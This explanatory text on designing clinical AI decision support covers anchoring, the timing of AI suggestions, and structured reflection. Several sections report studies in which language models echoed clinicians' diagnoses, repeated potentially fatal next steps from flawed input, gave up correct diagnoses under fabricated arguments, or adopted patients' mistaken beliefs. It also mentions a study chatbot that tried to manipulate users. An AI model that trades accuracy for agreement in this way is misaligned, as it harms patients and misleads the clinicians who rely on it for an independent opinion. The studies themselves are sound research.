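A hospital can let the AI go first at one stage of a visit and the doctor at another. For the man with chest pain, the software could begin with a short list of possible diagnoses that includes both heart attack and torn aorta. It would not rank them by likelihood, since that would reveal the AI's leading diagnosis. The doctor would then know to measure the blood pressure in both arms. The software would show its leading diagnosis and point out any disagreement only after the doctor had recorded a diagnosis.

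This arrangement is meant to keep the benefit of the early list without the anchoring that an early verdict can cause. None of these trials tested it. It would fail if doctors disregarded the AI's diagnosis at the end, as the veterinary radiologists did. To prevent this, the software could require doctors to respond to each important disagreement. Fogliato and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI-first workflows. A radiologist who rejects the AI's confident opinion on a critical finding would write down the reason or consult a second radiologist.

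## Keeping the AI's second opinion independent of the clinician's

Having the clinician answer first protects their judgement from the AI's influence, but some systems then give the model the clinician's answer along with the case, so that it can compare that answer with its own. The model may repeat the clinician's diagnoses, and the clinician may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

The problem is related to sycophancy, which *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes as language models' tendency to favour agreement with the user over factual accuracy. A clinician can see when a model openly agrees. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible effect, in which the model includes the clinician's diagnoses in a list it presents as its own analysis.

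### Repeated diagnoses in a clinician-first trial

In their trial, Everett and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to complete an independent analysis before considering the clinician-first physicians' answers. Session transcripts suggested that it had not. The researchers therefore took 29 of the model's analyses from each group and checked how often they contained everything that clinician-first physicians had listed for the same vignette.

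| | Model saw only the case (AI-first) | Model also saw the physician's answers (clinician-first) |
|---|---|---|
| Included all the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Included all the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

For the diagnoses, that is 1 of 29 analyses against 14. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the cases came from only two of the six vignettes. They also did not report whether the repeated diagnoses were right, so the result shows a loss of independence but not whether accuracy fell.

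The instruction probably failed because GPT-4 still received the physician's answers in the same text as the case, and any part of that text can affect its output.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on a larger set of answers from the same trial. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8% of runs when the model was given only the case, and in 79% when it was also given the physician's answers.

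### How much an echo is worth

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a heart attack in 100 patients with chest pain and is right about 70 of them. An independent AI diagnoses a heart attack in 80% of the patients who have one and in 20% of those who don't. A second AI reads the doctor's diagnosis, repeats it half the time, and otherwise performs like the first.

| | Independent AI | AI that repeats the doctor half the time |
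|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the doctor is right | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Agrees when the doctor is wrong | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Doctor is right when the AI agrees | 56 of 62 (90%) | 63 of 81 (78%) |
| Doctor's mistakes that the AI disputes | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

When the AI echoes the doctor, the likelihood ratio of agreement falls from 4 (0.8/0.2) to 1.5 (0.9/0.6). A doctor who thinks the echoing AI is independent will believe, after it agrees, that the risk of error is 10% when it is really 22%. Disagreement is just as informative with either AI, because the doctor is wrong in 63% of the disputed cases, but it happens half as often with the echoing one.

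*Majority rules*, a review of how people combine opinions, reports that they consistently fail to account for correlations between advisers. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion backed by a false consensus as in one backed by independent sources. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* reports a small average preference for independent sources, though most participants found both kinds of consensus about equally persuasive. This research concerns opinions in general, so doctors using an AI might do better or worse.

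In Everett and colleagues' trial, 97% of the clinician-first physicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential. The AI's repetition of their own diagnoses may have contributed, but 96% of the AI-first physicians also agreed, and the AI had no diagnoses from them to repeat.

### When the clinician has missed the diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to measure how a clinician's input changes a model's answers. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 21 settings that differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. In each setting, they ran every case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's differential and next steps, and the case with a flawed version of the expert's answer. To make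 the flawed version, they deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose. The prompt told the models not to mimic the clinician.

The expert's answer raised the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the flawed answer lowered it by 5.4 points. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so the gain is less useful than it looks. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the gain came from better reasoning or from copying.

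A second opinion matters most when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, but in those cases seeing the clinician's list made the AI less likely to find it. GPT-5 with reasoning turned off listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when given only the case, and in 65.1% when also given a list without that diagnosis, a drop of 10.4 percentage points. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped very little. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings.

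Clinicians rated 246 of the substituted next steps as potentially harmful. The table gives the average share that the models repeated.

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The middle column counts a step even if it appeared in only one run, so a clinician who asks once would see fewer harmful steps than the column suggests. The models would also have proposed some of these steps without seeing the flawed answer. At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 31% of the severe steps at least once, but the flawed answer raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a point, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o.

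### Arguing with the model

Clinicians can also influence a model after it has answered. Several of the internists who used AMIE told McDuff and colleagues that their follow-up questions could lead it to conclusions the evidence did not support.

To measure this, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a diagnosis from its list, then gave it a clinician's argument for a different one. The argument supported the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

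| | Accepted a correct argument | Accepted a wrong argument | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |

If either the doctor or the model is right, the ratio is the likelihood ratio for the model's change of answer, which measures how strongly the change supports the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to agree therefore learns nothing about the patient from its agreement. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 change their answers more selectively, but they also keep their original answer after almost three quarters of correct arguments, so an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong.

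Newer models are still influenced by who is speaking. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice clinical questions. When Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with the clinician, it switched to the clinician's answer 3.5% of the time if the prompt attributed that answer to a medical student, and 14.4% of the time if the prompt attributed it to a specialist.

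Supporting reasons had a larger effect. GPT-4o abandoned 1.2% of its correct answers when given a bare wrong answer, and 31.2% when the wrong answer came with a plausible fabricated argument. It corrected 19.6% of its mistakes when given a bare correct answer, and 93.5% when given a valid argument. But leaving out the clinician's reasons does not reliably keep the AI's opinion independent. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when the clinician offered no reasons, compared with 42.9% when the clinician gave reasons.

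Patients can also sway the AI's diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's mistaken belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. A chatbot that interviews patients before a visit may therefore have adopted the patient's diagnosis before the doctor types anything.

### When the wording of the case misleads both

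A model that never receives the clinician's diagnosis may still receive the case in the clinician's words. Wang and Redelmeier (*Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, *NEJM AI*, 2024) tested how models respond to wording that can trigger ten known biases. According to Petrova (*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, 2025), Wang and Redelmeier prompted GPT-4 to respond as 500 imaginary clinicians, who each answered two versions of ten vignettes with the same facts in both.

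GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten tests. It always included a clot in the lung among its diagnoses when a vignette opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the vignette opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. It also recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of responses when the vignette gave survival rates, but in 12% when it gave death rates. That 63-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap found among physicians in earlier research. In the remaining test, GPT-4 accounted almost perfectly for how common a disease is, which doctors often fail to do.

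The 500 simulated clinicians were one model answering the same pairs of vignettes many times, so the percentages apply to those wordings, not to order or framing in general. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the framing effect and had some biases in the opposite direction, and both models are now old. Still, a doctor who suspects lung disease will probably mention it first when summarising the case, and a model working from that summary could miss the same clot.

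Some cases are also hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). If both are wrong in 1.5% instead, the model is right less often on the cases clinicians get wrong than its overall accuracy suggests. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such figures for its own cases.

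### Running the model on the case alone

The most direct remedy is to send the model the case without the clinician's diagnosis, save its output, and show it only after the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, so that neither opinion influences the other. The software can then send a separate request to compare the two. It should keep the model's original list visible and unchanged, because Lopez and colleagues warn that combining the opinions can bring the anchoring back.

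When a model readily conforms to the clinician's opinion, they recommend getting its differential before sharing that opinion, but they did not test this with clinicians. The best evidence for keeping the opinions separate comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had five language models diagnose 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed, then merged the lists by a weighted vote. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time.

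However, a computer did the merging, and no physician had to decide whether to accept the result. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old.

The case may be hard to separate from the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues removed clinicians' reasoning from their vignettes, but a hospital record contains working diagnoses in triage notes, referral letters and test requests. A designer could send the model the measurements, the test results and the patient's own account instead of the doctor's summary. None of these studies compared the two kinds of input.

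### Changing the prompt or repeating the request

Sometimes the model has to see the clinician's answer, for instance to criticise it. Lopez and colleagues tested prompts that said the clinician was not confident, described the user as inexperienced, or did both, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These prompts largely restored the correct diagnoses that the models had lost after seeing a flawed answer, and kept the benefit of seeing an expert's answer. The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The prompts did less to stop the models repeating potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without the new prompts, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

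Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty. That would miss mistakes clinicians are confident about. In Staal and colleagues' experiment, residents were about as confident when wrong as when right. The software could instead tell the model that every user is unsure or inexperienced, but the model might then discount good input. When Zhu and colleagues attributed a correct answer to a medical student, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.2 points lower than when it was given no opinion.

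A flawed answer lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points. More reasoning reduced that loss to between 1.7 and 4.4 points, but it also led to the stubbornness described above. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning made no consistent difference.

Another option is to run the same request many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. In Lopez and colleagues' data, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. The comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1% fully counts a step that appeared in only one of 20 runs, although a clinician who asked once would have had only a 5% chance of seeing it. The filter also cannot remove a mistake that the model repeats consistently, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs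 Agree, Are They Right?*, likewise warns that a model's answers can agree with one another because of a bias or a memorised rule of thumb.

### Adding a second model

A second model can also echo the clinician, so it too should receive only the case, without the clinician's diagnosis. Even then, it adds less than an independent opinion would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Zöller and colleagues found that when both diagnoses in a pair were wrong, they were more likely to match if they came from two models than from a model and a physician. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on a general benchmark, two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

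*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the loss. The errors of nine models on a text-classification task had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

By the same formula, two such models count as 2/1.391, or about 1.4, independent votes. The correlation may be different for diagnosis, and none of these studies tested whether a second model helps keep the AI's opinion from echoing the clinician's.

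Another clinician costs more but is less likely to share the model's mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose sending every disagreement between clinician and model to an independent second clinician, and Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar rule. Both rules would depend on the model not having read the first clinician's answer. In the example of the 100 patients with chest pain, the independent AI would send 24 of the doctor's 30 mistakes for review, while the echoing AI would send only 12.

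## Delaying the suggestion or showing it only on request

Software can delay the AI's suggestion, or show it only when the clinician clicks, without making the clinician record a diagnosis first. Both are forms of cognitive forcing, which are steps that make a person think before accepting an answer. Almost all the evidence about them comes from people who are not clinicians.

### Four devices with different purposes

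Designers can use timing to reduce anchoring in four ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the AI suggests "heart attack" for the man with chest pain.

- With a fixed wait before the answer appears, the doctor has the patient's findings on the screen but no suggestion. The doctor should use the wait to form a hypothesis, then check the suggestion against it.
- With a minimum reading time, the doctor sees "heart attack" at once but cannot accept it for, say, 20 seconds. The doctor should use that time to look for reasons to move away from it.
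- With display on request, the doctor sees the suggestion only after clicking a button. People who choose to ask may read the answer more carefully, and they avoid the irritation that unsolicited advice can cause.
- With extra time for selected cases, the software slows the doctor down only when the AI is unsure, and so more likely to be wrong.

None of these guarantees that the doctor thinks about the case.

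### Carbohydrates in photographs of meals

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants were US adults recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three quarters of the questions. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

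Some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs showed the same material after a 30-second wait, after the participant clicked a button, or after they gave an answer. During the wait, the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
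| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing made participants less likely to accept a wrong ingredient, but it recovered only 19 of the 41 points of accuracy they had lost because of wrong advice. It did not improve overall accuracy across the questions.

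The likely reason is that forcing also made people reject good advice, which is how *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the result. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this 5-point loss almost cancelled the 19-point gain when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, forcing would improve the choice of ingredient only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and the complete answer only if it was wrong more than 40% of the time. These thresholds are rough, but they suggest that delaying a very accurate model's advice could do more harm than good.

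The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether making people wait for the suggestion works as well as having them answer first. The designs may also have worked for different reasons. For example, participants who never clicked the button to see the suggestion could not follow a wrong one, but they had not necessarily thought harder.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though neither difference was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues stress that people resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and people may have trusted the AI less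 because they had caught its mistakes.

The researchers also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among these participants and from 50% to 37% among the rest. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the difference between 20 points and 13 points is too small to show that the two groups respond differently.

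### Treating anchoring as a shortage of time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as an error in applying Bayes's theorem. A biased reasoner raises the initial odds and the two likelihood ratios to different powers, which gives each too much or too little weight:

final odds = (initial odds)^γ × (ratio for the findings)^α × (ratio for the AI's answer)^β

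All three powers should be 1. In anchoring, β, the power on the AI's likelihood ratio, is greater than 1. Suppose a doctor starts at even odds between a heart attack and a torn aorta. The AI suggests a heart attack, with a likelihood ratio of 6, but the findings are nine times as probable with a torn aorta as with a heart attack. The final odds on a heart attack should be 6/9, a probability of 40%. If β is 2, the AI's ratio becomes 36 and the final odds become 36/9, a probability of 80%, so the doctor accepts the wrong diagnosis.

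The proposed remedy, giving doctors more time, is based on the theory that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, so people stop at the first plausible answer. More time should let them keep adjusting. But if a doctor doesn't know that the findings point to a torn aorta, the findings won't change the doctor's odds for that diagnosis (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the doctor will stay with the AI's answer however much time there is.

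Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time reduces anchoring on AI predictions. They asked 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course. The participants practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view, and could not move on until 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds had passed. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had.

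This is the closest available test of a minimum reading time, but the allotted time seems to have been both a minimum and a maximum. The result may therefore show that time pressure makes people follow the AI, as a countdown did with pathologists, rather than that a compulsory wait makes them question it. A compulsory 20 seconds might not help a clinician who can already take as long as necessary.

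### More time when the AI is unsure

Time spent on one case usually has to come from another. Rastogi and colleagues showed mathematically how best to divide a fixed amount of time among cases, assuming that extra time raises accuracy when the AI's confidence is low and lowers it when the AI's confidence is high. Under that assumption, the best division is to spend as much time as possible on the low-confidence cases and as little as possible on the others.

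Their second experiment tested this rule on 479 people, who each judged 40 students. The AI's confidence was high for half of the students and low for the rest. Participants had three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had some basis for correcting it.

| | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
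| AI, about 18 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if unsure and 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. People resisted the AI's mistakes better only when they were also shown that its confidence was low, and even then they did far worse than people without AI. No group saw the AI's confidence without the special timing, so showing the confidence may have produced the whole improvement. Overall accuracy did not rise significantly in any group.

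The rule also depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable sign of whether it is right. In this experiment, its high-confidence predictions were right only 70% of the time, so about 6 of its 16 mistakes were in cases that participants had to judge in 10 seconds. If a diagnostic model were often wrong when its confidence was high, the rule would likewise rush doctors through some of the cases that most need their attention.

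Adding a forcing step to a simpler measure also may not help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Participants followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that one question about an AI's assumptions reduced over-reliance in writing tasks, but that adding a second question might be useless or even harmful. A hospital should therefore not assume that combining a wait with several other checks will work better than using just one of them.

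### What is known about clinicians

None of these experiments involved physicians diagnosing patients. Buçinca's and Rastogi's teams expect their results to apply to experts because experts also take mental shortcuts. But doctors know far more about their task than these participants did, and they face real consequences and frequent interruptions.

A search found no clinician trials from 2025 or 2026, in radiology or elsewhere, that tested a fixed wait or a minimum reading time. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists four commonly studied factors with clear effects: clinicians' attitudes to AI, their expertise, the AI's explainability and whether the AI is correct. The timing of the display is not one of them. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that studies of computer aids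 shown after a radiologist's own reading have had inconsistent results.

The largest body of real-world evidence on a delayed display comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines an AI used at 12 German sites. When the AI classifies a mammogram as highly suspicious, an alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The radiologist must then accept or reject the alert.

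Among 260,739 women screened with the AI, it rated 3,959 mammograms highly suspicious, and radiologists saw an alert for 2,233. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the rest, so they did not defer to the AI automatically. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in these women, though a second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it. No radiologists saw the alerts immediately, so the study cannot show how much the delay contributed.

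The same software shows radiologists a "normal" tag before they read mammograms that look clearly healthy. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those without a verdict from the software. Screening found cancer in 20 of 154,891 "normal" mammograms (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one radiologist used the AI, and in 25 of 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. The cancer counts are small and the rates are unadjusted, but one would expect such a gap if the early tag made some radiologists less careful.

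Delaying the suggestion may also do little to help clinicians notice that an AI is becoming less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI whose reliability gradually declined. Half saw its advice immediately, and half saw it after making an unaided assessment. Only three physicians in each group reported the decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes, ten in the immediate group and eight in the delayed group said they had noticed it.

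### Waiting without thinking

A 30-second wait is likely to improve the diagnosis if the doctor spends it reading the patient's notes, but not if they answer a message or stare at the screen. Even among the 47 paid volunteers in Rastogi's first experiment, only 15 said they frequently used all of their time, while 24 said they did so occasionally and 8 rarely or never.

A 30-second wait per patient takes 20 minutes out of a shift with 40 patients. Thirty seconds is also almost twice as long as the German radiologists typically spent on a mammogram tagged "normal". If the hospital does not add staff or reduce the number of patients, clinicians will have to spend less time on other work.

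A delay can also be dangerous in an emergency. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding an AI's prediction until clinicians have made a preliminary choice, but three of the experts consulted wanted an exception for urgent warnings, such as those about a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 30-second delay might not matter much for the man with a torn aorta, but his doctor might never see a warning that appears only on request.

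### Clinicians who do not ask

Showing the AI's suggestion on request works well only if clinicians ask for it when their own diagnosis is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician starts with 75 correct diagnoses and reaches 84 after seeing the AI's answer every time. Suppose the clinician instead asks for that answer in only 30 cases, but responds to it as before.

| | AI always shown | Asks equally often when right or wrong | Asks three times as often when wrong |
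|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the clinician sees the AI's answer | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Helpful switches | 12 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Harmful switches | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct at the end | 84 | 77.7 | 81.6 |

In the middle column, the clinician asks for the suggestion in 30% of all cases. In the last column, the clinician asks in 60% of the cases they got wrong and 20% of those they got right. The middle column may be closer to practice, because the residents in Staal and colleagues' experiment were about as confident when wrong as when right. Showing the suggestion only on request reduces harmful switches, but in this example it also loses much of the AI's benefit.

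*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes software for finding clots in the lung that notifies radiologists, who must hover over the notification to see the AI's prediction. The researchers logged how many notifications each of 148 radiologists viewed. Hospitals can collect the same data, but an overall viewing rate of 30% would fit either of the last two columns, so they would also need to know how often clinicians looked when their own diagnosis was wrong.

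The German alert avoids this problem because it appears without a request when the AI's reading differs seriously from the radiologist's. It interrupted radiologists in under 1% of examinations. The software needs the clinician's answer to make this comparison, so the alert cannot be combined with a simple wait or button.

### Working around the delay

A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may accept inconvenience more readily than ordinary consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems. But a busy doctor can still open the AI's answer before looking at the patient's notes, leave the delay running in another window, or put the case into a different chatbot that answers immediately.

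Some of the German radiologists also bypassed their system. They could read each examination in either the AI's viewer or their ordinary one, and Eisemann and colleagues observed that they switched between the two according to the AI's tag. As a result, mammograms tagged "normal" made up 59.4% of the examinations read in the AI's viewer and 53.3% of those read in the ordinary one. The AI's alert could appear only on mammograms without the "normal" tag, so radiologists who switched to the ordinary viewer for those mammograms lost the alert too.

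## Prompting for alternatives and teaching clinicians about bias

A delay only gives clinicians time to think, while a prompt can give them a specific task, such as naming another diagnosis or listing the findings that do not fit the first one. Training aims to change how clinicians diagnose later patients without a reminder. Most trials of prompts and training predate language models. They studied mistakes that began with a misleading detail or the clinician's own first impression, not with an AI's suggestion.

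### Asking what else it could be

"Consider the opposite" is an instruction to look for reasons one's current judgement may be wrong. A doctor who has written "heart attack" would ask which findings count against it and what else could explain them. Kourtidis and colleagues cite experiments in which the instruction reduced anchoring, overconfidence and confirmation bias, and a review that found it among the most effective remedies for bias in health-related judgements.

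Instructions meant to improve diagnosis have to be specific. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies with 2,732 medical students and doctors. In two of the studies, participants who had to consider alternative diagnoses were more accurate than those who went with their first impression or received no specific instruction. By contrast, simply telling participants which style of reasoning to use, such as careful or quick, made no significant difference in five of seven studies. Lambe and colleagues suspect that such instructions amount to little more than telling people to "think harder".

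A study of practising doctors in Israel shows the same contrast. Each case contained a misleading detail, and asking the doctors to reconsider the diagnosis without that detail helped, while warning them to watch out for such details did not. Nobody knows beforehand which detail of a real case is misleading, but a doctor who has seen an AI's suggestion knows where that suggestion came from. Software could therefore ask, "What would you diagnose if you had not seen the AI's answer?" The study did not involve AI, so applying its result this way is a guess.

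A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause before a doctor or team commits to a diagnosis. Lambe and colleagues list it among the proposed remedies but describe no trial of one. Its value probably depends on what they do during the pause.

A content checklist names the diseases to rule out, such as a torn aorta in a patient with chest pain. A process checklist prompts doctors to check whether they have considered alternatives or might be biased. In one study that Lambe and colleagues reviewed, a checklist of possible diagnoses improved accuracy over intuitive diagnosis, while a checklist about bias did not. In another, a checklist helped only when participants could look at the case again. The one study set in a working hospital found a trend towards longer differentials that was not statistically significant.

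### Structured reflection on one case

Structured reflection combines these prompts into a fixed procedure. Mamede and Schmidt (2022), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe the version that their group in Rotterdam has developed and tested for some 15 years:

1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
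4. List the findings that should be present if it were right, but are absent.
5. Write down another diagnosis that would be possible if the first were wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. Do the same for any further alternatives.
6. Rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The example is a 48-year-old man who came to an emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness while climbing stairs. Two similar attacks in the past month had passed within hours. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years and had stopped three years earlier. He was wheezing, and his chest X-ray was clear. His blood oxygen was low during the attack and returned to normal afterwards. The table is a shortened version of a fourth-year medical student's analysis.

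| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, cough, chest tightness, attacks on exertion that pass, low oxygen | Age at onset, no allergies, no family history | Use of extra breathing muscles, prolonged breathing out | 1 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | Long-term smoker, middle age, wheezing, low oxygen | Symptoms come and go | Phlegm, constant cough, acidic blood, faint breath sounds | 3 |
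| Clot in the lung | Breathlessness, chest tightness, wheezing, smoker, heart tracing | Normal breathing rate, normal neck veins, clear X-ray | Rapid breathing, coughing blood, risk factors for a clot in the leg | 2 |

Suppose an AI had suggested COPD, citing the wheezing and the years of smoking. Both are true, so a doctor who checked only those would accept the suggestion. The next two columns show the problem. COPD usually causes symptoms between attacks, but this man felt well between his. Step 4 is probably the easiest to skip without a prompt, because absent findings do not appear in the notes.

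Reflection is limited by what the clinician already knows. In the table, the student counts the low oxygen as evidence for asthma and COPD but not for a clot, which also commonly causes it.

### When reflection helps

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants and pooled those on guided reflection. Guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations (plausible range 0.23 to 0.52), so an average clinician who reflects would score better than about 65% of those who do not.

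Results varied widely around that average, depending on the case. Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, had 42 Brazilian residents diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection improved accuracy on complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. A later experiment summarised by Mamede and Schmidt added medical students and found a different pattern for them.

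| Effect of reflection | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | No difference | Accuracy rose by more than 35% |
| Students | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |

Reflection helps most when a case is hard enough for the first impression to be wrong but the clinician knows enough to correct it, which fits the knowledge account of bias. Reflection should therefore help a doctor reject a wrong AI suggestion about a familiar disease, but it might lead a novice away from a correct suggestion about an unfamiliar one.

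Reflection can also undo the effect of a misleading cue. In one experiment, residents read a Wikipedia page about either Q fever or Legionnaires' disease, and later the same day they misdiagnosed more of the cases that resembled the disease they had read about. When they reflected on these cases, their accuracy returned to the level of residents who had not read about that disease. The effect of an AI's suggestion might be harder to undo, because it is offered as advice about the patient, and the residents had no reason to treat the page that way.

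In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), 61 final-year students diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions. They had 30 seconds to give a first answer for each photograph. One group then spent three and a half minutes reflecting on the photograph, while the other spent that time looking for medical terms in a word puzzle.

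| | Reflection | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Correct at the end | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Change (points) | +3.8 | −2.1 |
| Confidence at the end | 64.3% | 58.9% |

The reflection group's final score was 11 points higher, but that group was already ahead by more than 5. The difference between the two groups' changes in score, about 6 points, is a better estimate of the benefit and is close to the average in Prakash and colleagues' review. Reflection did not significantly change the students' confidence or bring it closer to their accuracy. In both groups, the number of photographs that students thought they had diagnosed correctly was not significantly related to the actual number.

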